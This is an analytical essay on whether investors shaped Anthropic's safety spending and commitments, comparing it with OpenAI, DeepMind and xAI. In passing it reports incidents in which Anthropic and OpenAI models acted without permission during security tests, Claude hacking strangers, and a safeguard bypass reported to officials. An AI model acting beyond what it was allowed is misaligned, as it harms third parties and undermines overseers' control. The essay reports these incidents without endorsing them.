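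The lost contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but the company had risked far more. Officials had threatened the supply chain label before Anthropic refused, and Hegseth claimed the label would stop all government contractors from using Claude in any part of their business. Anthropic told a court that billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue were in danger. It had reason to stress the harm in a lawsuit, and its run-rate revenue still rose from about $19 billion in early March to more than $47 billion in May. The refusal also won it customers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store within days.

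Several investors tried to end Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) cites seven people who described talks in which investors told Anthropic's executives that they supported the company but wanted a solution. Amodei discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture firms Lightspeed and ICONIQ also contacted the company, and some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration. Some investors were annoyed that Amodei had antagonised the Pentagon, which one person called "an ego and diplomacy problem".

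Amazon was in an awkward position because Anthropic had supplied its classified services through Amazon's cloud. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up in a meeting with Hegseth. A trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote to Hegseth expressing concern about the label, but did not name Anthropic. Other backers' silence is harder to interpret, because one told Albergotti that speaking up could make things worse, and another said Anthropic had asked them to say nothing.

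The investors also disagreed about the limits themselves. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds told Mathews that he respected Anthropic's position but that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital publicly praised Amodei as a champion of ethics. No investor is on record as telling Anthropic to drop the two prohibitions, but the Pentagon was demanding that, so a quick settlement would probably have required Anthropic to make some concessions.

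Anthropic kept the limits and went to court. A California judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion under a different law, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems.

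Some investors were still complaining in August that Amodei ignored even experienced technology executives on serious threats such as the Pentagon dispute, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information. One said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. The complaints may exaggerate how little he listens, since investors who got their way would have had less reason to talk to a reporter, but they are consistent with what happened in March.

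Here outside investors pressed the company on a costly commitment, and it did not give way. This is some evidence against the strong claim that funders decide how much goes to safety, but it is limited. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion, so investors had little leverage until it next needed money. The dispute was also about how a customer could use Claude, and an investor who failed to move Amodei on that might still have had some influence over a research budget.

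The founders' convictions explain the refusal well, but employees and customers mattered too. Some investors told Reuters that Amodei could no longer give in without alienating staff and consumers who had come to Anthropic because of his stand. Competition is a poor explanation, because Anthropic refused even though a rival was ready to take the contract.

Within three days, the same leaders with the same investors gave up a safety commitment in the scaling policy and defended another against the US government. The likeliest reason is that the two commitments carried different risks for the company. Losing the Pentagon as a customer would hurt sales, but Anthropic could go on training models. If it had paused alone, it could have lost its place at the frontier, which Amodei had treated as essential when he defended taking Gulf money.

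### Models held back or taken offline

Anthropic released Claude Mythos, one of its most capable models, only to organisations it had vetted, through an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing. By June the programme covered about two hundred organisations in more than fifteen countries. Amodei counts the delay of Mythos among the decisions that cost the company most. He hasn't said how much it cost, and outsiders can't easily estimate the amount, because a shortage of processors would have limited sales of a large new model anyway.

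Investors don't appear to have punished the company for the restriction. Its valuation more than doubled between February and May. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the restricted access became a selling point. It adds that customers can reward only the caution they can see, such as refusing a contract or limiting a release, and that decisions about whether to train the next model are hidden from them. SaferAI's lower grades had no visible effect on the share price. If this argument is right, customer demand encourages caution about releases but does little to encourage it in development.

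In June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either Fable or Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. Because it had no choice, the suspension isn't evidence of its willingness to pause. But according to the same essay, Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had taken a report of a way around the model's safeguards to the White House, and at least five other companies had also gone to senior officials. If so, Jassy helped to set off the shutdown of products from which Amazon profits as both a shareholder and a supplier. His motive is unclear, and he may simply have been worried about security. The episode challenges the assumption that strategic investors always push for faster releases.

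Anthropic also paused some training that summer, even though it had dropped its promise to do so five months earlier. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI took steps to pause some training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission during security tests. The length and scale of the pauses are not public, and both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the time.

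Nolan attributes the pauses partly to a letter in which employees of several developers asked for tools to slow automated AI research. A 28 July copy of the signature list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 names, including 533 people who worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. The Anthropic signatories were about 11% of its staff, by Revelio Labs' June estimate. Anthropic competes for scarce researchers, so it can't easily ignore a tenth of its workforce. Two developers with different investors also paused at about the same time, which suggests that the incidents and the staff mattered more than either company's shareholders.

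### Slowing down alone or only with rivals

Anthropic's position on a broader slowdown changed less in 2026 than Amodei's language did. Quartz (2026) reports that in June the company declined to call for an immediate pause by one developer because that would only change who was in the lead. It wanted several leading developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. The September proposal to pace frontier AI development kept that requirement for the expensive part.

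Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, publish its risk reports, and keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. None of this slows the next model much. Anthropic will slow its development and adopt the most demanding safeguards in its policy, such as protecting models from the best-resourced states, only if its rivals do the same. The one exception is its promise to delay when it has a clear lead. A lead over OpenAI in sales wouldn't be enough to trigger that promise, because OpenAI might still soon build an equally capable model. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a clear lead.

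Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that US antitrust law might prevent rivals from agreeing to a pause even if they wanted one, because companies that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. This gives Anthropic a real reason to involve governments, but it also lets the company sincerely support a slowdown for years without having to slow down.

No report describes how any investor reacted to the proposal before the listing, except that Moskovitz called for Anthropic to slow down. Investors have little to object to, because the proposal costs Anthropic nothing until competitors accept it, and it would then cost those competitors something too. One would expect such a proposal from a company that mainly fears its competitors, but a company that mainly fears its shareholders might make it too.

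### Amodei's list and Calvin's

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, whose job involves scrutinising AI companies, published a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought contradicted its mission. Amodei replied with his own list. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

Amodei's list includes supporting a California AI safety law, strictly filtering biology content, delaying Mythos, the Pentagon dispute, refusing to sell to Chinese companies, and giving 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin's includes $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research, the new scaling policy, and a draft law that would have overridden parts of state AI regulation. He also cites a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. The company later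 walked that letter back.

Amodei called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business, defended the scaling policy's flexibility as necessary, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the draft law better. Mowshowitz agrees that the items on Amodei's list were expensive and rejects the idea that they were schemes, but he thinks other considerations forced the company to act as it did in several cases.

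Both lists can be accurate, because they mostly concern different things. Amodei's list mainly covers restrictions on who can use Claude and for what, and support for regulation. Calvin's complaints are mainly about how fast Anthropic builds new models and what could stop it. Anthropic has repeatedly given up sales for safety, but there is much less evidence that it has slowed development for safety. Amodei explains this by arguing that a company has far more influence over the industry's standards when it is at the frontier. He was making much the same argument in July 2025, before the Gulf funds invested directly and well before the listing.

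### What current and former staff blame

Staff can describe things that aren't in contracts or essays, but most of them see only part of the company, and researchers seldom attend investor meetings. If an investor had asked Amodei for a smaller safety budget, a researcher might have noticed only that a request for more processors was turned down.

Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models, resigned in September 2026 after four months at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his shares vested, so he probably gave up a fortune and had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he criticised that company at least as harshly. His account of his motives is therefore unusually credible, though his short stay makes him a weaker source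 on how Anthropic had changed.

Coxon blamed competition. He said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would come under pressure to skip steps in overseeing its models. He thought the safety work was inadequate for the pressure on the companies, though he didn't call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. He also objected to private firms making such decisions alone.

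Two senior colleagues partly agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, said that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. "Commercial pressure" is the closest any of the three came to mentioning investors, but it could equally mean customers, sales targets or the cost of processors. Both men criticised Anthropic's prospects openly while still working there. The company's policy also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns, so fear of breaching a contract is unlikely to explain why nobody has described an investor's demand.

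Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. That could happen under any investors who supplied enough money to hire 5,000 people. The harshest quotation in the article comes from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who said many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". He was reporting other people's opinions of Anthropic, not his own experience there.

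*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) is the most useful account for dating the change. Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic as a junior employee in October 2022, when altruists had supplied nearly all its money. By November he was losing motivation. He had hoped to help decide how Claude could do the most good, but found that leaders had mostly decided already. They planned to earn revenue by automating customer support and similar work, which would help Anthropic raise more money to train bigger models and do more research.

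Vendrov was writing from memory four years later, and warns that he saw little of the company. But if he is right about the date, Anthropic chose its commercial strategy before Google, Spark or Amazon had invested, so those investors can't have imposed it. His account doesn't show whether leaders chose it partly to attract investors like them or because the founders thought safety research needed it.

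Attitudes at Anthropic were mixed from the start, although newcomers may have diluted the original ones since then. When someone at lunch in the early days said that everybody had joined out of worry about human extinction, a teammate replied that some of them just wanted to build cool things. In the same period, a co-founder complained on Slack about a surprise sushi dinner, because people weren't there to get rich.

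Other safety specialists have joined as the company has grown. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design Claude's character after almost seven years at the grantmaker, where he studied how advanced AI might seek power or deceive people. He was speaking only for himself, though he showed the post to both organisations' communications staff first. His move came two months after Qatar's fund invested, so the new shareholders evidently didn't deter him. That is modest evidence that the company's safety work is serious, since a person might also join a company because he thinks it dangerous and hopes to make it less so.

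### The early backers

Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic, and both have wanted AI to advance more slowly than it has. In March 2023 Tallinn signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded. Its signatories asked all developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Altruists had supplied most of Anthropic's money by then, but the company did not pause. However, Tallinn did not represent a united group of owners, because the largest altruist stake belonged to FTX's bankruptcy estate, which only wanted a good price for it.

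In 2026, Moskovitz called for Anthropic to slow down, but he had even less power to make that happen. He had no personal profit to protect, since his stake had gone to a nonprofit. Slowing down might well reduce Anthropic's value, and the nonprofit would bear part of that loss. He had also attended board meetings, so he is better placed than most critics to know how the directors weighed safety against speed.

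Anthropic's leaders seem to have followed their own judgement on the pace of development, even when altruists were the main funders. Someone who believes funders decide how much goes to safety could argue that Moskovitz's wishes no longer counted because the company had stopped needing his money. That argument works for 2026 but less well for early 2023, when altruists had supplied most of the money and one of the best known of them asked the whole industry to pause.

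## Other AI developers and other fields in which funders changed

The share of Anthropic's staff working on safety has probably fallen since 2022, while the company's funders changed. But the share may have fallen at every leading AI developer in those years, because they all began selling products and hired people to sell them. If it fell as far at a developer that kept the same funder throughout, Anthropic's new investors are a poor explanation for the fall.

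The usual method for this comparison is what economists call difference-in-differences. It takes the change at a company whose funders changed and subtracts the change over the same period at a company whose funders didn't. In an invented example, safety's share of staff falls from 20% to 12% at company A, which gets new funders, and from 15% to 9% at company B, which doesn't. A's share falls by 8 percentage points and B's by 6, so the method attributes 2 of A's 8 points to the new funders.

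The subtraction works only if A would have changed as much as B without its new funders, which nobody can observe. The answer also depends on whether the analyst compares absolute or proportional changes. Both companies lost two-fifths of their original share, so an analyst who compared proportional changes would conclude that the new funders had no effect.

Google DeepMind comes closest to company B, because it has had one owner since 2014. OpenAI's funders changed, as Anthropic's did, and xAI took Gulf money before Anthropic did.

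| Developer | Change of funders | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Charitable donors from 2015, Microsoft from 2019, then venture firms, SoftBank and Gulf funds | ChatGPT's success, the failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, conversion to a more ordinary for-profit company in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | None since Google bought it in 2014 | Merger with Google's other main AI laboratory in 2023, a shift from research towards products |
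| xAI | Elon Musk and private investors from 2023, Saudi money from May 2024, state funds from Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Oman from December 2024 | Merger with the social network X in 2025, takeover by SpaceX in 2026 |

### OpenAI and its 20% pledge

The clearest reported case of an AI investor's contract undercutting a safety commitment is Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI. OpenAI's charter promised that if a safety-minded rival came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. According to a New Yorker investigation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, put this clause at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed to keep it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger, and he recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed."

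Altman says he doesn't remember Amodei confronting him about it, and Amodei now runs a competitor, so the story calls for some caution. The promise was also about a distant event, not a research budget. Still, an investor that didn't control OpenAI apparently got a contract term that could have stopped the company from keeping that promise.

The larger change came in January 2023, when Microsoft invested again. Fortune (2023) reported that the deal, together with purchases by venture firms and others, valued OpenAI at just under $29 billion. Six months later, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. OpenAI therefore made its boldest safety promise after taking its largest commercial investment, which does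 not fit a simple account in which funders decide how much goes to safety.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI's managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra processors. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people.

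Four people who worked on or closely with the team later told the New Yorker that the team got 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power. A researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained, chief technology officer Mira Murati reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for work that earned money.

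The pledge was so vague that even these figures don't quite prove OpenAI broke it. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing it had secured by July 2023, which was a fixed quantity. Spread evenly over four years, that is 5% of the 2023 quantity each year. If OpenAI's total computing had tripled by the following summer, 5% of the old total would have been less than 2% of the new one. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant an even spread or a small share for three years and most of it in the fourth. If most of it was due in the fourth year, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep the promise, but it would hardly have disbanded the team after ten months if it planned to do so.

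In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of US senators asked OpenAI what percentage of its computing went to safety research, if not the 20% it had promised. OpenAI replied that it would keep the promise over multiple years, NDTV reported, but now described it as covering safety-related research in general. In its original announcement, OpenAI had reserved the computing for work on controlling superintelligence, though it expected many teams to contribute. Under the broader wording, it could count work on ChatGPT's ordinary safeguards toward the 20%.

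The reason for the team's shortage of processors is less clear. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost. Sutskever never returned to work, and nobody else on the team had enough standing to win it more processors. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Researchers on the team thought the company put products first. None of these accounts includes a request from Microsoft or any other investor, so internal politics and the demand for computing explain the shortage at least as well as funders do.

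Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, gave the best staffing estimate. He told Fortune (2024) that the number of people there working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by that August. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so 30 people would have been roughly 4% of the company and 16 about 2% at most. Before-and-after estimates by one person using one definition are rare, but Kokotajlo quit because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, and he may not have counted people who continued similar work on other teams. William Saunders, another former employee, supported the general picture when he told a Senate hearing that key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (Saunders, 2024).

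OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company put safety and research under a new vice president in July, as its head of safety left. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, while streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides agree that senior staff now do the work on separate teams for subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. They disagree about whether that arrangement still counts as a preparedness team.

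In October OpenAI also defended firing some safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust. The researchers said their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. A reshuffle of managers doesn't show whether OpenAI spent less on safety, though a company preparing to sell shares might well reorganize its safety teams to suit future investors.

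### Google DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind has published little about its safety staff. The best evidence is an August 2024 post by Rohin Shah and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They wrote that DeepMind's main team working on existential risk had grown by 39% in the previous year and by another 37% so far that year. The team had therefore nearly doubled in less than two years, while DeepMind's owner stayed the same.

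Safety's share of DeepMind's staff probably fell in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory. The owner stayed the same and nobody had to stop working on safety, but the combined company had far more employees.

The Future of Life Institute regularly asks developers how many full-time technical staff work on safety. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, OpenAI and Anthropic listed their safety teams without giving numbers. DeepMind returned the survey but didn't answer this question, and xAI didn't take part. In the institute's July 2025 survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025), one developer called the information confidential.

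xAI's safety effort appears to be very small. The institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there in 2026. Mentat, an unsigned web page that summarises Olson's column on safety headcounts, puts xAI's team at two or three people and OpenAI's at roughly 200. The page doesn't identify who reported those numbers, so they are only rough indications. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers normally publish (Fortune, 2025). That December, in another Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, xAI answered "No" when asked whether it had a plan to keep human-level AI controllable, safe and beneficial.

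It is hard to tell from xAI whether Gulf investment reduces a developer's safety work, because xAI seems never to have had a large safety team that new investors could have cut. Qatar's fund and MGX invested in xAI in December 2024 and later in Anthropic, yet the institute's panel gave Anthropic its highest overall grade, a C+, and gave xAI an F. If these investors decided how much goes to safety, the two companies should be more alike, and the difference is easier to explain by who runs them.

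The grades are not entirely independent of Anthropic's investors, because Tallinn, who is one of them, co-founded the institute. However, an outside panel of seven experts decides the grades, and it gave Anthropic only a D+ for existential safety.

### Whether Anthropic changed more than the others

A count of publications is the closest thing to trend data for several developers. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) examined 59 posts on OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 on Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 DeepMind papers since 2023. A language model classified each one by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. The share classified as safety fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind.

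This count is the best comparative evidence that funders drive allocation, since Anthropic's share fell while DeepMind's rose under the same owner throughout. But OpenAI also acquired commercial investors, and its share rose. Anthropic's share may have fallen only because it started to write more about its products, and counts of posts are a poor guide to staffing. The count does make it harder to explain Anthropic's probable decline as an industry-wide trend.

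Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions within about a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's share rose 4 percentage points more, but that difference doesn't measure the effect of its new investors, because OpenAI was taking new money too. Although their investors differed somewhat, the two companies made much the same shift, probably because both had products that businesses wanted to buy.

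By mid-2026, the institute found, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had replaced it. DeepMind still had the same owner, and Meta has long paid for its AI mainly from advertising profits. OpenAI's change began ten months before Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

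The four developers get their money from such different sources that funders are unlikely to explain why all four made the same retreat. This is strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic's Series G investors caused the change in its policy. It is much weaker evidence about staffing, because a company can withdraw a promise without reassigning any researchers.

Leaders of AI companies sometimes took similar public positions. Within days of each other in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a coordinated pause, and DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one too. Over a longer period, though, Altman softened his warnings about AI while Amodei strengthened his. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman AI might wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal. By June 2025, in "The Gentle Singularity", he mostly described the many wonderful things people would build.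 Amodei became more alarmed over the following year. Both men needed enormous sums from commercial investors, so that need can't by itself explain the difference.

### Problems with comparing developers

DeepMind is the only leading developer here whose main business is AI and whose owner stayed the same. If an analyst subtracted DeepMind's trend from Anthropic's, anything peculiar to DeepMind, such as its merger with Google Brain, would look like an effect of Anthropic's investors. A statistician would want dozens of developers whose funders changed and dozens whose funders didn't, and there may never be that many at the frontier.

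The definitions also differ, even within one company. Z.ai, a Chinese developer and one of the few to give the institute a number, reported 20 to 30 technical safety staff in December 2025 and "10+" the following July. The first figure covered three teams, including one that gives models their later training, while the second covered only a "Safety Center". The apparent fall may reflect only a change in what Z.ai counted, so it is not good evidence that the company's Hong Kong stock market listing in January 2026 led it to cut safety staff. Similarly, the 16 people Kokotajlo counted at OpenAI in 2024 and Mentat's 200 in 2026 are not evidence of a twelvefold increase.

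The developers also affect one another's staffing. Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on alignment, followed in August 2024. Each move lowered OpenAI's safety staff by one and raised Anthropic's by one, so an analyst who subtracted OpenAI's trend from Anthropic's would count each move twice. The analyst might also credit Anthropic's investors with a gain that came from a dispute at OpenAI.

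Shared investors can hide funders' influence from a difference-in-differences comparison. Google owns DeepMind and part of Anthropic, and Microsoft, Nvidia and MGX have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If one investor persuaded every company being compared to cut safety work by the same amount, their trends would match and the method would show no effect, because it can detect only influence that differs between companies.

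### What happened when funders changed elsewhere

Researchers in other fields can study hundreds or thousands of cases. They have found that funders can change what an organisation does, though the effect depends on how much control the funders get for their money.

In medicine, *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai, Grundy and Bero, 2018) reviewed 36 studies. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that companies tend to favour questions about things they can sell, such as drugs, over questions about topics like diet or exercise. Another seven used companies' internal documents, which described deliberate efforts to steer whole fields towards topics that helped the companies in court or in politics. No such documents are available for Anthropic. The topic comparisons are weaker evidence, because a company may simply pay researchers who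 already wanted to study its product.

Babina, He, Howell and colleagues (2023) dealt with that problem in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*. They followed researchers at 22 American universities whose narrow fields suffered sudden, temporary cuts in federal funding, which had little to do with what any individual wanted to study. Private money replaced only part of what was lost. The researchers then published less, especially high-quality basic research, and produced more patents, which more often belonged to private companies. These were the same people before and after the cuts, so selection can't easily explain the change. Some of it may come from having less money overall.

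Studies of ownership give mixed results. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that converted to for-profit status with 631 similar hospitals that didn't. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 at the others. But death rates and standard measures of care changed about equally in both groups, and the converted hospitals did not turn away from poor patients. The new owners had full control and wanted profit, but the study found no sign that they damaged the hospitals' social purpose.

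Results were worse in nursing homes bought by private equity firms, which buy companies to raise their value and sell them. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and Gupta, 2024) estimates that private equity ownership raised short-stay patients' death rate by about 11%. Healthier patients tended to choose these homes, so a simple comparison would have made the homes look safer than they were. The study corrected for this by using how far patients lived from each kind of home. The new owners also cut nursing staff. Nursing assistants' hours per patient fell by only about 3%, so a cut at Anthropic could still matter even if it were too small for outsiders to notice in the company's headcount.

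The university study is the closest parallel to Anthropic, because companies that sponsor research normally have no vote in how a university is run. They have influence because they choose which projects to pay for. Anthropic's investors mostly can't do that, because they buy a share of the whole company and its leaders decide how to divide the money between safety and everything else. Non-voting investors should therefore have less effect than research sponsors, except where a contract ties money to something specific, as Google's revenue targets do.

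The owners in the hospital and nursing home studies could replace the managers. Anthropic's outside investors can't do that while the founders hold most of the votes, so the studies are more useful as a guide to what might happen if the founders lost that majority. One plausible reason the hospital and nursing home results differ is that doctors and regulators quickly notice bad care in hospitals, while a frail patient who stays in a nursing home for a few weeks is poorly placed to judge it. Anthropic's customers would find it even harder to notice a cut in research on catastrophic risk, so the nursing homes are probably the better precedent.
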